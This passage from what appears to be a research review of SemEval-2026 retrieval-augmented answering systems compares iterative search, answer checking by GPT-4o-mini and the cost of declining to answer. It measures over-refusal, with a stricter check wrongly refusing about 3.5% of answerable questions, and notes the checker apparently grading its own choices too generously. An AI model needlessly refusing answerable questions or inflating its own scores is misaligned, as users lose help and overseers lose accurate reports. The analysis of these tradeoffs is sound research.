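An agent can search more than once, reading the results, deciding what is missing, and writing a new query until it has enough. If each search had an independent 60% chance of finding the evidence, two searches would find it 84% of the time and three 94%. Real gains would likely be smaller, because searches aren't independent and a model that misunderstands the question will probably misunderstand it again. In the chemistry experiments of *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, for example, some runs kept searching for the wrong group of chemicals.

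The winning retrieval system in SemEval-2026 took a simpler approach and sent five versions of the question at once. This protects against one bad query, but the system can't use a name found in the first results to write the next query. Searching repeatedly makes that possible but takes longer. Writing a query and searching took GLM-Dialog about 2 seconds, so three rounds at that speed would take about 6 seconds before the reply began. Faster models and search engines would shorten the wait, but each round would still have to finish before the next could start. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* leaves breaking up questions and checking the retrieved passages to future work, so its results don't show what an agent would add to a strong retrieval system.

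### Checking drafts and declining to answer

Bondarenko and colleagues, who won the track with gold passages, had seven language models answer each question, then used GPT-4o-mini to score each answer for faithfulness and pick the best. On answerable questions, the chosen answers scored 0.785, compared with 0.760 for a random choice among the seven and 0.782 for the best single model. Checking the answers therefore helped mainly by avoiding those of the weaker models, and would add almost nothing for someone who already knew which model was best. Bondarenko and colleagues say the system is too slow for live use.

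The checker also made some replies less helpful. On underspecified questions, the full system scored 0.367 and the best single model 0.381, apparently because GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification. GPT-4o-mini may also have graded its own choices too generously. It did the grading in the team's internal tests, which gave the system 0.98 for faithfulness, while the organisers gave it 0.93.

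Putting four worked examples in the prompt improved results with far fewer resources. Compared with carefully revised instructions, the examples raised the best model's score by 3.7 points out of 100 on underspecified questions and by 0.4 on answerable ones.

All these tests used gold passages, so they don't show whether a checker can correct a reply when retrieval fails. For example, a checker would need a second source or reliable knowledge of its own to reject the fan page's November date.

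When the evidence is missing, the best remedy is to decline, but a system that declines more readily will also refuse questions it could have answered. The two versions of Athanasiou and colleagues' evidence check allow a rough estimate of this cost. The stricter version caught 3 more of the 55 unanswerable questions (5.5%) and wrongly refused about 27 more of the 777 others (3.5%). If a wrong answer and a needless refusal are equally bad, the stricter version is better only when the share of unanswerable questions, u, satisfies

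0.055u > 0.035(1 − u),

which means that u must be above about 39%. Few products are likely to face so many questions that their documents can't answer. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a needless refusal, as it might for a medical or legal chatbot, the threshold falls to about 11%.
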